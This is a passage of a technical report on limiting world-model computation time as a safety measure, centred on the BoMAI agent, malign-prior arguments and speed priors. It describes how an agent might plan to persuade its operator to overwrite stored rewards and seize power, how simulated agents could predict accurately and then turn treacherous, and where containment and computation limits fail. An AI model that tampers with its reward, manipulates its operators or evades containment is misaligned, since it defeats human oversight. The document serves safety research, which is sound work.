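# Limiting the computation time of learned world-models as a safety measure

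## What a learned world-model is and how an accurate one can be dangerous

A world-model is a program that takes an agent's actions as input and predicts what the agent will observe next and how much reward it will receive. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which people steer a system by giving it numerical rewards, an agent with a good world-model can compare plans before trying any of them. It runs the model on each plan and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. If the agent learns its model from experience, nobody chooses how the resulting program works internally, and past data test only its predictions for actions the agent has already taken. Two programs can fit those data equally well and still lead the agent to opposite choices when a new kind of action becomes available, and one of those choices may be disastrous.

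One proposed remedy limits the computation that a world-model may use, in the hope that dangerous programs are slower than harmless ones. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) develops this idea for a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). Nobody could run BoMAI, because its candidate programs include simulations of the entire world. BoMAI is still useful because every part is exactly defined, so people can prove theorems about it and debate the assumptions.

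### Learning by Bayes' rule

BoMAI starts with an enormous list of world-models, for instance all computable ones, so that the true environment is somewhere on the list. Each world-model ν has a prior weight w(ν) greater than zero, and the weights add up to 1. Given everything that has happened so far and a new action, ν assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward. After a history h, Bayes' rule gives the new weight of each model:

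w(ν | h) = w(ν) · P(h | ν) / Σ w(ν′) · P(h | ν′)

Here P(h | ν) is the probability that ν gave to the observations and rewards in h, taking the agent's actions as given, and the sum runs over all the models on the list.

A toy case shows what the rule can and cannot do. An agent has three models and keeps pressing the same button. Model A, the simplest, assigns probability 0.5 to a reward of 1 at each press. Models B and C both assign it 0.9 and differ only in their predictions about a second button, which the agent has never touched. Suppose the first three presses all bring a reward of 1. A's weight becomes proportional to 0.70 × 0.5³ = 0.0875, B's to 0.20 × 0.9³ = 0.1458 and C's to 0.10 × 0.9³ = 0.0729. Dividing each by the total gives the middle row.

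| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| After 3 rewards of 1 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 23.8% |
| After 10 rewards of 1 | 0.6% | 66.2% | 33.1% |

The data nearly rule out A. The ratio of B to C stays at two to one for as long as the agent presses only the first button. The agent's expectations about the second button therefore depend on the prior, which is why people who worry about dangerous world-models spend so much time on priors.

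At the start of each episode (a fixed number of timesteps), BoMAI picks the model with the highest posterior weight and plans with that model alone. This is the leading model, or maximum a posteriori model. In the toy case, A leads at first and B leads after three presses. Many Bayesian agents instead average over all their models.

### The sealed room

The computer that runs BoMAI stands in a room with a human operator. BoMAI's action at each timestep is a string of text on a screen. The operator reads it, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and opening it ends the episode. The argument for BoMAI assumes that no information can leave while the door is closed. In his forum thread *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen sketches how one might build such a room: a glass box inside two layers of vacuum and two of concrete, a Faraday cage, an operator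 who types by blocking laser beams, and explosives that destroy everything if the pressure in a vacuum layer rises. One commenter still would not trust the room to contain a superintelligent system, because information might leak through channels nobody has discovered.

A sufficiently capable ordinary reinforcement learner would have a reason to seek power, because controlling the world would let it control its reward signal. It would get the most long-run reward by seizing that signal and removing anyone who might take it back. BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode. Its text can affect the outside world only through the operator after he leaves the room, and by then the episode's last reward has already been given. Gaining power in the outside world therefore can't increase the reward that BoMAI maximises.

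The agent also has to explore, which can be dangerous. As Cohen remarks in the thread, a curious agent would eventually have to try killing everyone to check that this wasn't a cheat code. BoMAI instead explores by handing whole episodes to a human mentor, a different person from the operator, who chooses the actions. The probability of such an episode is min{1, η · IG}, where IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain from watching the mentor and η is a constant. When this probability p is below 1, IG equals p/η, so the information BoMAI expects to gain in that episode is at least p · IG = p²/η. Because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, the sum of all the p² has a finite expected value, so p must shrink towards zero and the mentor takes over less and less often. Cohen and colleagues also prove that in the long run BoMAI's reward is at least as high as the mentor's would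 be. They expect it to be far higher, but this is speculation.

The argument about power is incomplete because it concerns what is physically true of the room, while BoMAI plans according to its leading model. If that model predicts that outside events can affect this episode's reward, BoMAI will plan for those events, and the concrete walls can't prevent this. So the agent has to learn that the outside world is irrelevant. Cohen and colleagues think it would learn this early, because the door would sometimes open too soon during the mentor's episodes and the reward would stop. That pattern is much easier to learn than a detailed model of a world the agent never sees directly. They present this as an informal expectation, and their theorem covers only what happens eventually.

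### Two models that agree about every past reward

Cohen and colleagues were worried by the example of two world-models, ν\* and ν†. Both contain an excellent simulation of the room, the operator and the world beyond. ν\* runs the simulation until the operator enters the reward, and outputs that number. ν† continues the simulation for another year, then outputs whatever reward the simulated computer's memory holds for the original timestep.

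Suppose the operator likes an answer and types 0.7, which the computer stores. Unless somebody tampers with the machine, its memory still holds 0.7 a year later, so both models correctly predict 0.7. The same is true of every other reward in the agent's history, so Bayes' rule cannot separate the two models, just as it could not separate B from C.

Suppose the agent considers a message that would persuade the operator to find a way, after leaving the room, to overwrite the stored rewards with 1s. The operator might rate the message poorly and type a reward of 0.3. Under ν\* the message earns 0.3, less than an honest attempt at the task. Under ν† it earns 1, and the only thing that might be better is a more elaborate plan that makes the overwriting more certain and keeps anyone from reversing it. An agent that plans with ν† therefore has all the reasons to seek power that the sealed room was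 meant to remove, even though its predictions are perfect until it acts on those reasons.

Cohen and colleagues say that a world-model associates reward with some feature of the real world if, for every sequence of actions, the rewards it outputs have the same distribution as that feature would have. They call the model benign if the feature does not depend on any outside-world events that depend on the current episode's actions. ν\* is benign because the operator types the number before anything outside can react. ν† belongs to a class they call memory-based, in which the feature has always matched the reward the operator entered, but the episode's actions affect the feature through the outside world. From here on, this report uses "malign" in a broader sense, for any world-model that has been accurate so far and would lead the agent to harmful plans.

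"Benign" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. The operator is inside the room, and the agent can gain a lot of reward by manipulating him. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to the word in Cohen's thread, giving the example of someone who asks whether certain symptoms call for emergency treatment, when they do. If BoMAI answers yes, the operator leaves and the reward stops, so BoMAI gets more reward by answering no. The paper now calls the agent "unambitious" and uses "benign" only for the model.

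In the same thread, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that ν† requires a special safeguard. To do harm, the agent has to take an action for which ν† and ν\* predict different things, and the result then reduces the weight of the wrong model. That can happen only finitely often, so in the limit the agent does no harm. Cohen accepted the logic but wanted a proof that did not rely on dangerous behaviour along the way. He seems right, because a guarantee that permits a finite number of attempts to seize control of the world offers little protection. A successful attempt might not even count against ν†, since the agent learns from its memory, which it would have altered.

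The paper's solution is to make ν†'s extra year take extra computation. In the 2019 design, a random draw decides whether the operator gets amnesia on his way out, so a program like ν† must guess the draw before it can simulate what follows, and it wastes computation whenever it guesses wrong. A prior that penalises slow programs can then favour ν\*.

### Models with agents inside them

The program ν† computes an unwanted quantity as the reward, and the agent's own planning then causes harm that nothing inside ν† intends. A malign simulator, by contrast, predicts by simulating a world containing agents, and those agents produce the predictions. They may predict accurately for years, with a normal account of what reward is, and then change the output for their own purposes.

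Christiano argues that a learner might consider such a program, though the reason is far from obvious. His argument starts from the Solomonoff prior, the standard idealisation of a preference for simple hypotheses. The prior gives a program of length L bits a weight proportional to 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight, and running time has no effect on it. Xu (2020) sets out the argument at length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, using the example of someone who wants to predict what a particular person will type next.

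Several programs could do this. One simulates the person and the room, another the Earth, and another the whole universe from its beginning. The universe may well take the fewest bits to write down, because its starting conditions are simpler than those of a room with a person in it. But the program must also specify where in the universe to find the typing, which could take a great many bits. Another program could simulate some other, simpler universe whose inhabitants have a reason to simulate ours and publish what the person types.

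Xu compares this to an invented programming language in which programmers must type every character ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in that language is to put an ordinary program in quotation marks and call the command that executes quoted text. If the invented language had any security features, the quoted program would bypass them. A simple universe with clever inhabitants might be a similar shortcut, with the same security problem.

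The rest of the argument is roughly this. Very short rules can generate rich worlds; the usual example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. In some such worlds, evolution produces agents with goals. These agents notice that their physics is simple and conclude that programs simulating their world have significant weight in the Solomonoff prior. They work out which places in their world a short program would read its output from, and take control of them. They use those places to write accurate predictions of some other world's data until someone in that world relies on the prior for an important decision. Then they write whatever will influence the decision in their favour.

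Xu roughly estimates that the Game of Life takes about 6 bytes to specify on a convenient machine. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take another 8, and the instruction for reading the output 2. Xu widens the total of 16 bytes to a range of 10 to 1,000. Any program that fits the data surrounding an important decision must be much longer, perhaps a million bytes, so the description of the alien universe looks short in comparison. The aliens can also concentrate their efforts, because they need to predict well only in worlds that use a version of the prior that favours them, a fraction Xu guesses is one in a million to one in a billion, and only for important decisions, perhaps one in a thousand.

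These figures show little more than that the idea is not absurd. Concentrating effort is worth 20 to 30 bits for the choice of worlds and another 10 for the choice of decisions, or four or five bytes of program length in total, but the guess about the size of the alien universe is uncertain by nearly a thousand bytes. The estimate of 8 bytes for a pattern that leads to intelligence is based on a ten-cell pattern that grows forever and a twelve-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game, and both are a long way from a civilisation.

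### Doubts about the malign prior

The debate over malign priors remains unsettled. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page last edited in February 2026, lists ten posts for and against, dated from June 2018 to April 2025.

A program that predicts well and later turns treacherous may be shorter than one that only predicts well. Cohen argued the opposite to Dai in the thread, saying that if simulated aliens would choose some prediction method, the method alone should be faster and shorter than the whole simulation. Dai replied that the method alone may be very long. He gave the example of finding the shortest program that gets a robot from a planet without technology to another star. A script containing every invention the robot will need would be huge. A general intelligence that wants to get to another star could be much smaller, because it would come up with the inventions as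 it went. The treacherous turn needs no extra code either, since the aliens think of it themselves.

Christiano made the same point in symbols. If the laws of physics take n bits and a fast, usable approximation of them takes N bits, with N much larger than n, the aliens need only the n bits, because they can derive the approximation by reasoning. Cohen countered that a program for "do science" should be shorter than one for "do science, then betray", and that the most powerful prediction methods people have found tend to have short descriptions. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether good prediction in a complicated world has a short description that does not involve an agent with goals. Neither side could prove its case, but Cohen awarded Dai's objection $120, the largest of his prizes.

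A different objection is that the prior may simply be correct. If a sound way of weighing hypotheses implies that one is probably inside a simulation, perhaps one should believe it, and then it makes little sense to call this an attack. Wyeth (2025) used to hold this view but partly gives it up in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, because Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that it runs on a computer, inside a world, to inform somebody's decision. Under the prior, its data might just as well come from the middle of a star, so a benign hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that they come from a particular machine on an inhabited planet. A hypothesis involving aliens who care only about decision-makers needs fewer extra bits, because the aliens' interest already implies most of that information. This difference looks to Wyeth like a real mistake in the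 prior, and therefore something an adversary could exploit.

He still guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, because the adversaries' universe must meet so many conditions. It has to be simple and to evolve intelligent life fairly early, since pointing to a very late moment takes extra bits. Its inhabitants have to care about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical error, and they need enough computing power for a great many simulations. Their hypothesis also loses probability, perhaps slowly, as important moments pass without any intervention. Xu considers the related objection that the aliens might decide the effort takes too many resources, and answers that the resources needed are roughly fixed while the number of worlds to influence is large. Civilisations with opposed aims might also cancel one another out, but Xu replies that the exponential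 penalty on length may leave one simple civilisation with most of the influence. The second answer seems better, since the first assumes that influencing those worlds is worthwhile.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, argues in a review beneath Xu's post that the danger is not peculiar to an uncomputable prior. In her view it requires a preference for simple hypotheses, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own inputs and outputs, and enough intelligence to reason about what kinds of civilisation exist across possible universes. An agent with all of these might ask why it is itself and not someone or something else, and find that "someone is simulating exactly my point of view" is the shortest answer. She thinks this could happen with neural networks and with priors that penalise slow hypotheses. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign"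 is a special case of a simpler argument*, also holds that the Solomonoff formalism is not essential. A sceptic who replied to Kosoy found it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent sure of any such theory, or acting on it against people standing in front of him. Kosoy replied that he should imagine a theory that also explained the exact values of physical constants, though no one knows whether such a theory exists.

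Error bounds give only limited protection against a malign simulator. A commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out that an inductor restricted to programs below some length and running time still makes only a limited total amount of error compared with any good predictor that meets the same restrictions. But a malign simulator can do harm within that limit. It can predict correctly until the occasion that matters and then make one large error, or it can give false predictions only about actions that the agent then never takes.

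BoMAI plans with a single leading model, which may offer some protection. Cohen argued in the thread that in a mixture of models, alien programs that together held a tenth or even a fiftieth of the posterior might be able to take over. With a single leading model, they cannot pool their weight, and one of them would have to rank first to have any influence. Christiano did not see how this helped, because if simulated agents supply the simplest model for most possible laws of physics, the top-ranked model will probably be one of theirs.

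In BoMAI's guarantee, the argument about wasted computation covers memory-based models such as ν†. For malign simulators, Cohen and colleagues rely on a separate premise, the No Grue Assumption, named after Nelson Goodman's invented colour, which is green until some date and blue afterwards. Under this assumption, a world-model that follows one routine for a while and then a noticeably different one has a lower prior weight than a model that follows one of them throughout. Cohen told Dai that an earlier version of the assumption ruled out the treacherous aliens. Dai argued, however, that a simulated civilisation can change its behaviour without any addition to the program. The May 2019 version partly addresses this objection by requiring the assumption to hold only when the penalty on slowness is severe enough. Anyone persuaded by Dai and Christiano can accept this version only if simulating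 a whole civilisation takes so much computation that the penalty outweighs the shortness of its program.

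## Choosing the form of the computation limit

A designer who wants to stop slow world-models from leading can give them less prior weight or leave them out altogether. Cohen and colleagues give them less weight. BoMAI's list consists of pairs, each made up of a Turing machine (a simple formal model of a computer) and a number ℓ, which is how many computation steps the machine may use per episode. The prior weight of a pair is proportional to

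S^(−2−ε) · (c₁S)^(−c₂S) · β^ℓ

Here S is the machine's number of internal states, which corresponds to program length. There are (c₁S)^(c₂S) different machines with S states, where c₁ and c₂ depend on how the machine is constructed, so the middle factor divides the weight equally among machines of the same size. The first factor, with a small positive ε, makes the weight of large machines fall fast enough for the agent to start with a finite amount of uncertainty, as the proof about exploration requires. The last factor is the speed penalty, which multiplies the weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each extra step per episode.

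The list includes a copy of each machine for every value of ℓ, which sets the copy's time allowance. A copy with too small an allowance eventually halts and stops predicting. Among the copies with enough time, all predict equally well, but those with larger allowances have less weight. The highest-ranking of these is therefore the one with the smallest sufficient allowance, so the penalty in effect depends on how much time the machine needs.

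### Why accuracy eventually outweighs the penalty

Weights are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale, where a difference of one nat is a factor of e, or about 2.72. Each extra step per episode lowers a model's weight by ln(1/β) nats, which is 0.105 when β = 0.9. If a model needs 200 more steps per episode than another of the same size, its initial weight is about 21 nats lower, a factor of roughly 1.4 billion.

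Suppose the slower model predicts slightly better, giving the events of an episode a probability that is on average 1 per cent higher than its rival's, an advantage of about 0.01 nats. The prior penalizes slowness only once, but Bayes' rule adds this advantage after every episode, so the slower model has the higher posterior probability after about 2,100 episodes. A smaller β only delays this.

| β | Starting disadvantage for 200 extra steps | Episodes until the slower model leads |
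|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 21 nats | 2,100 |
| 0.5 | 139 nats | 13,900 |
| 0.1 | 461 nats | 46,100 |
| 0.001 | 1,382 nats | 138,200 |

With any β above zero, BoMAI will keep moving to slower models as long as they are more accurate. If the most accurate model is a simulation of physics that takes a huge amount of computation, BoMAI will eventually use it.

This doesn't contradict the safety theorem, which needs the penalty only to separate models that predict equally well. ν\* and ν† agree about every past reward, so the ratio between their weights stays at its prior value. β has to be small enough for the penalty to outweigh any advantage ν† has in program length, but the penalty doesn't have to outweigh differences in accuracy. But if a malign simulator predicts better than every equally fast benign model, the penalty will keep its weight down only for some number of episodes.

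Lowering β also makes BoMAI slower to learn. Cohen and colleagues' upper bound on the expected sum of the squared exploration probabilities is inversely proportional to the prior weight of the true environment. If simulating that environment takes 1,000 steps per episode, a β of 0.9 multiplies the bound by 0.9^(−1000), or about 6 × 10⁴⁵. Actual exploration may be far below the bound, but the proof does not rule out the human mentor having to take over for an enormous number of episodes before the agent performs well.

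### Hard caps

A cap of s computation steps per episode excludes every world-model that needs more. An excluded model has a prior weight of zero, and because Bayes' rule only multiplies weights, its weight stays at zero however accurate its predictions are.

Suppose a benign model takes 1,000 steps per episode and a malign model built on the same simulation takes 1,100, so that the slowdown ratio κ is 1.1. A cap of 1,050 admits the benign model and permanently excludes the malign one. A cap of 1,200 admits both without favouring the faster one, so the malign model will lead if its program is shorter. A designer can guard against this by combining a cap, which limits how elaborate any model can become, with a penalty that favours the faster of two equally accurate models below the cap.

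A cap may exclude the true model. BoMAI's convergence theorems assume that the true environment has positive prior weight. Under the β^ℓ prior, this holds whenever some program can simulate the environment within a fixed number of steps per episode, however large, because β^ℓ never reaches zero. A cap below what the true model needs gives that model zero weight, and the bound on exploration, which has that weight in the denominator, becomes infinite. The proofs that BoMAI's predictions approach the truth and that it eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor also fail.

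The proof that the leading model eventually becomes benign also fails. It relies on accurate predictions, and it compares each memory-based model with a fast benign model that must be on the list. An agent under a low cap might still predict well enough to be useful, but it would have none of BoMAI's guarantees. Raising the cap gradually could help find a level that is both safe and useful, but this has its own problems.

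Caps of this kind are older than BoMAI. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, used them to make a computable version of AIXI, an idealised, uncomputable agent that averages over all computable environments. In his first attempt he kept only environment models of at most l bits that run within t steps, and weighted them by length alone. He expected many problems to fit under such limits, such as classification and finding the minimum of a function, but he gave the chemistry of biomolecules as an example of an environment that is hard to calculate, where the limits could again exclude the true model. Hutter abandoned the attempt because its planning was pure brute force. With enough extra time, the agent would beat any brute-force chess program, but such programs play very badly in a reasonable amount of time.

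His second version, AIXItl, puts the cap on policies, the programs that choose actions. Each policy outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward. The agent keeps only the policies for which it can find a proof, of limited length, that they never overestimate the reward. In every cycle it runs all of these policies, sets the estimate of any policy that exceeds t steps to zero, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Each cycle takes on the order of t · 2^l steps, and 2^l is about 10³⁰ when l is only 100 bits.

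AIXItl would not keep out malign world-models, even though it limits the computation time of the policies it runs. It uses proofs to check each policy's claimed reward against the expected reward under a mixture of all environment programs, weighted by length and with no limit on their running time. Malign simulators are part of that mixture, so they can still affect which policies seem good. To help with safety, a computation limit has to apply to the hypotheses that produce the agent's expectations.

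### Speed priors

Schmidhuber proposed a prior that favours fast programs long before BoMAI existed, and for reasons unrelated to safety. In *The Speed Prior* (2002), he objected that Solomonoff's prior gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative gives the data that no program can produce within t steps a total probability at most proportional to 1/t. In an article for Serious Science, he describes this as a reasonable way to translate limits on resources into prior probabilities, and he applies it to the history of the whole universe, assuming that a finite program computes that history.

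Schmidhuber defined his prior with a procedure called FAST, which runs programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits, allowing 2^(i−L) steps for a program of L bits. In phase 10, for example, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Programs that first produce the data in a later phase add less to the data's probability.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, analysed this prior together with a variant of their own. If a program of L bits takes t steps to produce the data, Schmidhuber's prior gives it a weight of 2^(−2L)/t, up to a constant factor, and the variant gives it 2^(−L)/t. The variant directly expresses a cost in the style of Leonid Levin, a theorist of computation:

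cost = L + log₂ t

A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 20 + 10 = 30, and a 25-bit program that takes 16 steps scores 25 + 4 = 29. A lower score is better, so the variant ranks the longer, faster program first. Schmidhuber's prior counts length twice, which makes the scores 50 and 54, so it ranks the shorter program first.

Because of the logarithm, these priors penalize slow programs very little. If one model takes 1,000 steps per episode and another takes 1,200, the slower one loses log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits. Under BoMAI's penalty with β = 0.9, it loses about 30 bits. A Levin-style cost would therefore favor the slower model if it were malign and just one bit shorter. Modifying the simulation so that it requires more computation doesn't help. If the two models take 2,000 and 2,400 steps, the Levin-style difference is still 0.26 bits, while the difference under BoMAI's penalty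 doubles to about 61.

Filan and colleagues prove that the contribution of slow programs becomes negligible under their variant, but only if those programs are slower by more than a constant factor. Suppose one program produces n symbols of data within f(n) steps. The contribution from programs that take more than g(n) steps becomes negligible relative to that program's if f(n)/g(n) tends to zero. A malign model that always takes 1.1 times as long as a benign one doesn't meet this condition, because its handicap stays at a factor of 1.1 however much data the agent collects. This matters because a constant-factor gap is what people hope to find between malign and benign models.

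In return for this leniency, the variant is good at learning. Filan and colleagues consider sequences from any source whose probabilities a program can calculate, to within a constant factor, in polynomial time (time bounded by some fixed power of the sequence's length). After each prediction the predictor suffers a loss between 0 and 1. If L is the total loss to expect from a predictor that knows the source, then after n symbols the variant's expected loss exceeds L by at most

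2D + 2√(L · D)

where D grows no faster than a constant times log n. When the source is deterministic and correct predictions cost nothing, L is zero, so the total loss grows only logarithmically. The bound works because the logarithm of a polynomial is itself logarithmic, so the charge for computation time rises much more slowly than the amount of data.

Filan and colleagues obtain the same logarithmic result for Schmidhuber's prior on deterministic sequences. Whether it holds for random sequences is an open question, and they suspect it does not. A program that reproduces a series of coin flips must contain the outcome of every flip, and Schmidhuber's prior penalizes each of those bits twice. The shortfall can therefore grow as fast as the data, so the resulting bound is useless.

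BoMAI's penalty is much larger than a Levin-style penalty but doesn't grow. In a Levin-style penalty, t is the time taken to reproduce the whole history, so a program that takes 1,000 steps per episode has a time penalty of 23 bits after 10,000 episodes and 30 bits after a million, and its weight eventually falls to zero. Under BoMAI's β^ℓ with β = 0.9, the same program has a penalty of about 152 bits at the start, and nothing is added later. Cohen and colleagues describe theirs as the first speed prior "to have a grain of truth on infinite sequences". They don't elaborate, but this is probably because the true environment keeps a fixed positive prior weight even if the agent runs forever.

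All of these priors take a lot of computation to evaluate. Filan and colleagues show that Schmidhuber's prior can be approximated in exponential time and their own in doubly exponential time, but neither in polynomial time. To prove the last point, they suppose that a polynomial-time approximation exists and build a sequence whose next symbol is always the one it considers less likely. That sequence would itself be computable in polynomial time, so the predictor should make only logarithmically many errors on it, yet it would be wrong every time. If the actual sequence is computable in polynomial time, polynomial time is enough for Schmidhuber's prior and exponential time is enough for theirs. Limiting the computation time of each world-model therefore doesn't imply a similar limit for the agent that has to compare them all.

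Filan and colleagues also contrast their variant with an earlier method by Vladimir Vovk, in which the designer fixes in advance how long the calculations may take and how much of a program they may read. Vovk's predictor runs in polynomial time, but it can't learn a source that needs a higher polynomial than the one the designer chose. Filan and colleagues see this as a drawback because the choice is arbitrary and permanent. For someone worried about malign models, the main attraction of Vovk's method is that evidence cannot override the limit, though the designer still has to choose the right one.

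### How BoMAI counts steps

The phrase "ℓ steps per episode" suggests that a model gets ℓ steps in each episode and loses any that it doesn't use. Cohen and colleagues in fact apply the limit to the running total. A machine halts if the steps it has taken since the beginning exceed

ℓ × (number of episodes) + n

The slack, n, is a one-time allowance of computation that is the same for every machine. It exists because starting a simulation of the world may take far more computation than continuing it. The formula counts an episode only when the machine has read the episode's last action, so during the first episode a machine can use only the slack.

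A very large n would cover any start-up computation, but it would also delay the penalty on slow models. Suppose n is a million and a malign model needs 1,100 steps per episode. A copy of it with an allowance of only 1,000 exceeds it by 100 steps each episode, so the slack lasts for 10,000 episodes. Until then, the copy's prior weight contains β^1000 when it should contain β^1100. The eventual result doesn't change, but a dangerous model has an undeserved advantage for a long time.

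Unused steps carry over. If the nominal allowance ℓ is 1,000 steps per episode and a model uses 900 in each of 10,000 episodes, it accumulates a million unused steps, not counting the slack. It could then use more than a thousand times its nominal allowance in the next episode. A strict cap of 1,000 steps per episode would prevent this.

Letting a model save this much computation seems a real weakness against malign simulators. A simulated civilisation could use little computation on its predictions for years and save the rest for the one episode that matters. It might not even have to use the saved steps in an episode that actually takes place. When BoMAI compares plans, every hypothetical continuation starts from the same history with the same million saved steps, so the simulator could use them all on one plan and still have them for the next.

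Cohen and colleagues need the limit to apply to a running total because their argument about ν† concerns averages. In any one episode, ν† may guess the amnesia draw correctly and waste no computation. Over many episodes, by the law of large numbers, its average waste settles above some positive amount, so ν† eventually exceeds a total that is enough for the benign model. A running total also accommodates variation in the benign model's computation, since that model has to simulate what happens outside the room between episodes. If some of those intervals are much more eventful than others, a strict cap would have to be high enough for the most eventful one.

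A designer could compromise by letting unused steps expire after some number of episodes, or by limiting how many a model can save. Either rule would let a model use more steps in some episodes than in others, without allowing a million at once. But Cohen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover such a rule, and the rule would exclude a benign model that occasionally needed a very large number of steps.

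The limit also depends on what counts as a step. Each machine gets its randomness from a tape of coin flips, and BoMAI doesn't count steps in which the machine only moves along this tape, writing nothing and moving no other head. Without this exception, a machine could not produce a probability of exactly one third within a fixed number of steps. It can flip two coins, assign one outcome to each of three of the four results, and try again if the fourth comes up, but it may have to try again any number of times. Cohen and colleagues say that no other computation is exempt from the limit.

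Levin-style costs are less sensitive to how steps are counted. Filan and colleagues allow one machine to simulate another with polynomial overhead, because cubing the running time only triples its logarithm. Under β^ℓ, counting a model's steps as 2,000 instead of 1,000 would square its speed factor, which at β = 0.9 is a loss of another 105 nats.

### Worst-case and average-case limits

Strict caps limit the worst case, and a running total limits something close to the average. They catch different kinds of misbehaviour.

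An honest program might take 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 steps on four tasks. A second program does the same work but also spends 200 steps on its own plans whenever a cap of 1,000 steps per task leaves room. It uses 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,000 steps, so it never exceeds the cap. The cap has to allow enough time for the hardest task, so it doesn't prevent misbehaviour on the easier ones. But the honest program averages 700 steps per task and the second averages 850, so an average limit of 750 would exclude only the second program.

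An average limit has the opposite weakness, because it can miss rare episodes that use many extra steps. A program that uses 20,000 extra steps in one of every 1,000 episodes, and is otherwise as fast as an honest program, adds only 20 steps to its average. A strict cap of 1,000 steps would stop the program during that one episode. The average also depends on which episodes are included. If a program uses no extra time during training and begins to misbehave only later, its average over the training episodes will show no extra steps. If the limit also lets the program save unused steps, it can use them when it misbehaves.

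These weaknesses are a good reason to use both limits, with an average limit close to what honest work requires and a higher ceiling on any single episode. The ceiling would have to be high enough for the most demanding episode an honest model might encounter. Even together, the limits would not exclude a program whose misbehaviour takes hardly any computation.

### Limits that are too severe

A very low cap or a very small β leaves almost no useful world-models. In BoMAI's machines, moving to the next action takes a step, and an episode contains m actions by the agent plus the random draw about amnesia. A model with fewer than m + 1 steps per episode eventually can't even read what the agent has done.

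With slightly more time, a program can read the actions, ignore them and output random bits. An agent that plans with this program expects the same reward from every action. The agent is harmless but useless while this is its leading model.

As the limit loosens, lookup tables become possible. A lookup table stores answers and retrieves them, so it can be very fast but very long. A small β favors this trade. When β is 0.9, saving one bit of program length makes up for about 6.6 extra steps. When β is one in a million, saving one step makes up for about 20 extra bits, so a program does better by storing almost anything it would otherwise have to calculate. Such a table can reproduce the agent's past perfectly yet contain nothing about actions the agent has never tried, which is where the agent most needs good predictions.

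If the limit is only a penalty, gains in accuracy will eventually favor better models, but under a cap the agent may be stuck with lookup tables and guesses until someone raises it. A strict limit also might not keep out dangerous programs once the tasks become varied. The forum review *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* considers the claim that a strong speed prior would prevent deception, because a program with hidden goals has to think about them while also doing its task. It replies that, with enough variety in the tasks and large enough models, a preference for speed will select programs that learn how to solve each new problem. These fast learners tend to arrive at the simplest solutions, so the speed prior would in effect turn back into a simplicity prior, and the risk of deception could return.

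## Setting a time penalty that removes slow malign models

In the May 2019 version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that a severe enough speed penalty eventually leaves BoMAI with a benign leading model. More precisely, there are a slack n₀ and a penalty β₀ such that, for every slack above n₀ and every β below β₀, with probability 1 there is an episode after which the leading model is always benign. The proof gives no way to calculate n₀, β₀ or the number of that episode.

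The speed penalty removes only memory-based models such as ν†. Cohen and colleagues need two more assumptions to show that every other malign model eventually stops leading.

### Why the operator sometimes loses his memory

Although ν† looks a year ahead for every reward, it isn't far slower than ν\*, because it has to simulate that extra year only once. Suppose there is one episode a day. ν† simulates the world until a year later to predict the first day's rewards, then continues the same simulation for one more day to predict the second day's. After the first episode, it simulates one day of the world per episode, as ν\* does. A large enough slack covers the extra year, and the speed penalty is then the same for both models.

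To run so far ahead, ν† must predict what BoMAI will do during the coming year. In Cohen and colleagues' pseudocode, ν† simulates BoMAI's choices along with everything else and saves the simulation's state before each choice. When a real action differs from the predicted one, ν† returns to the saved state and simulates again from there. But BoMAI chooses its actions deterministically, except in episodes that the mentor takes over, which become rare. A good simulation of BoMAI would therefore seldom have to go back, so the designer needs to add an event that no program can predict.

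Cohen and colleagues place this event outside the door. The operator leaves through an antechamber, where with a fixed probability q he has to take a drug that makes him forget the episode. The world-models receive the result as if it were one more action, with a value of 1 for amnesia and 0 otherwise. This entry comes after the last reward of the episode, so ν† has to output the rewards before it can read the result. But computing those rewards requires simulating what happens after the operator leaves, which depends on whether he remembers the episode, so ν† has to guess the result.

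A coin toss whose result the computer ignored would not work as the random event, because a cleverer version of ν† could handle the coin separately and leave the rest of its simulation alone. Amnesia is harder to separate because the operator's memory is how an episode affects the outside world. A model that predicts the same future whether or not he forgets isn't modelling how information leaves the room with him, so it is benign.

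### How the wasted computation adds up

Let μ\* be the fastest world-model, meaning the one that needs the smallest allowance of steps per episode, among those whose rewards are the ones the operator actually enters. After an episode, μ\* doesn't simulate anything until it has read the result of the amnesia draw, so it never guesses the result. Cohen and colleagues assume that a memory-based model falls at least d₁ steps further behind μ\* each time it wrongly guesses that the operator will remember, and at least d₂ steps each time it wrongly guesses that he will forget. Both numbers are positive and the same for all memory-based models. They call this the Useless Computation Assumption.

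One commenter on the paper doubted the assumption, because BoMAI's rewards depend on how the operator thinks, and simulating what he does after he leaves might be a good way to find that out. Even simulating the wrong future could then be useful. Cohen replied that some of this computation may well be useful, but that the argument holds as long as a shorter computation achieves the same thing. He wanted to derive the assumption from a general principle, that the quickest way to simulate one course of events never includes simulating an incompatible one, but he couldn't formalise the principle. The commenter suspected that it is false, because in a fractal world every detail of one possible history might recur inside another. For the real world, the assumption seems plausible only in its weak form, in which d₁ and d₂ may be very small, and the smaller they are, the more severe the speed penalty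 has to be.

Let θ be the probability that a model guesses amnesia in a given episode. The guess is independent of the draw, so the expected waste is

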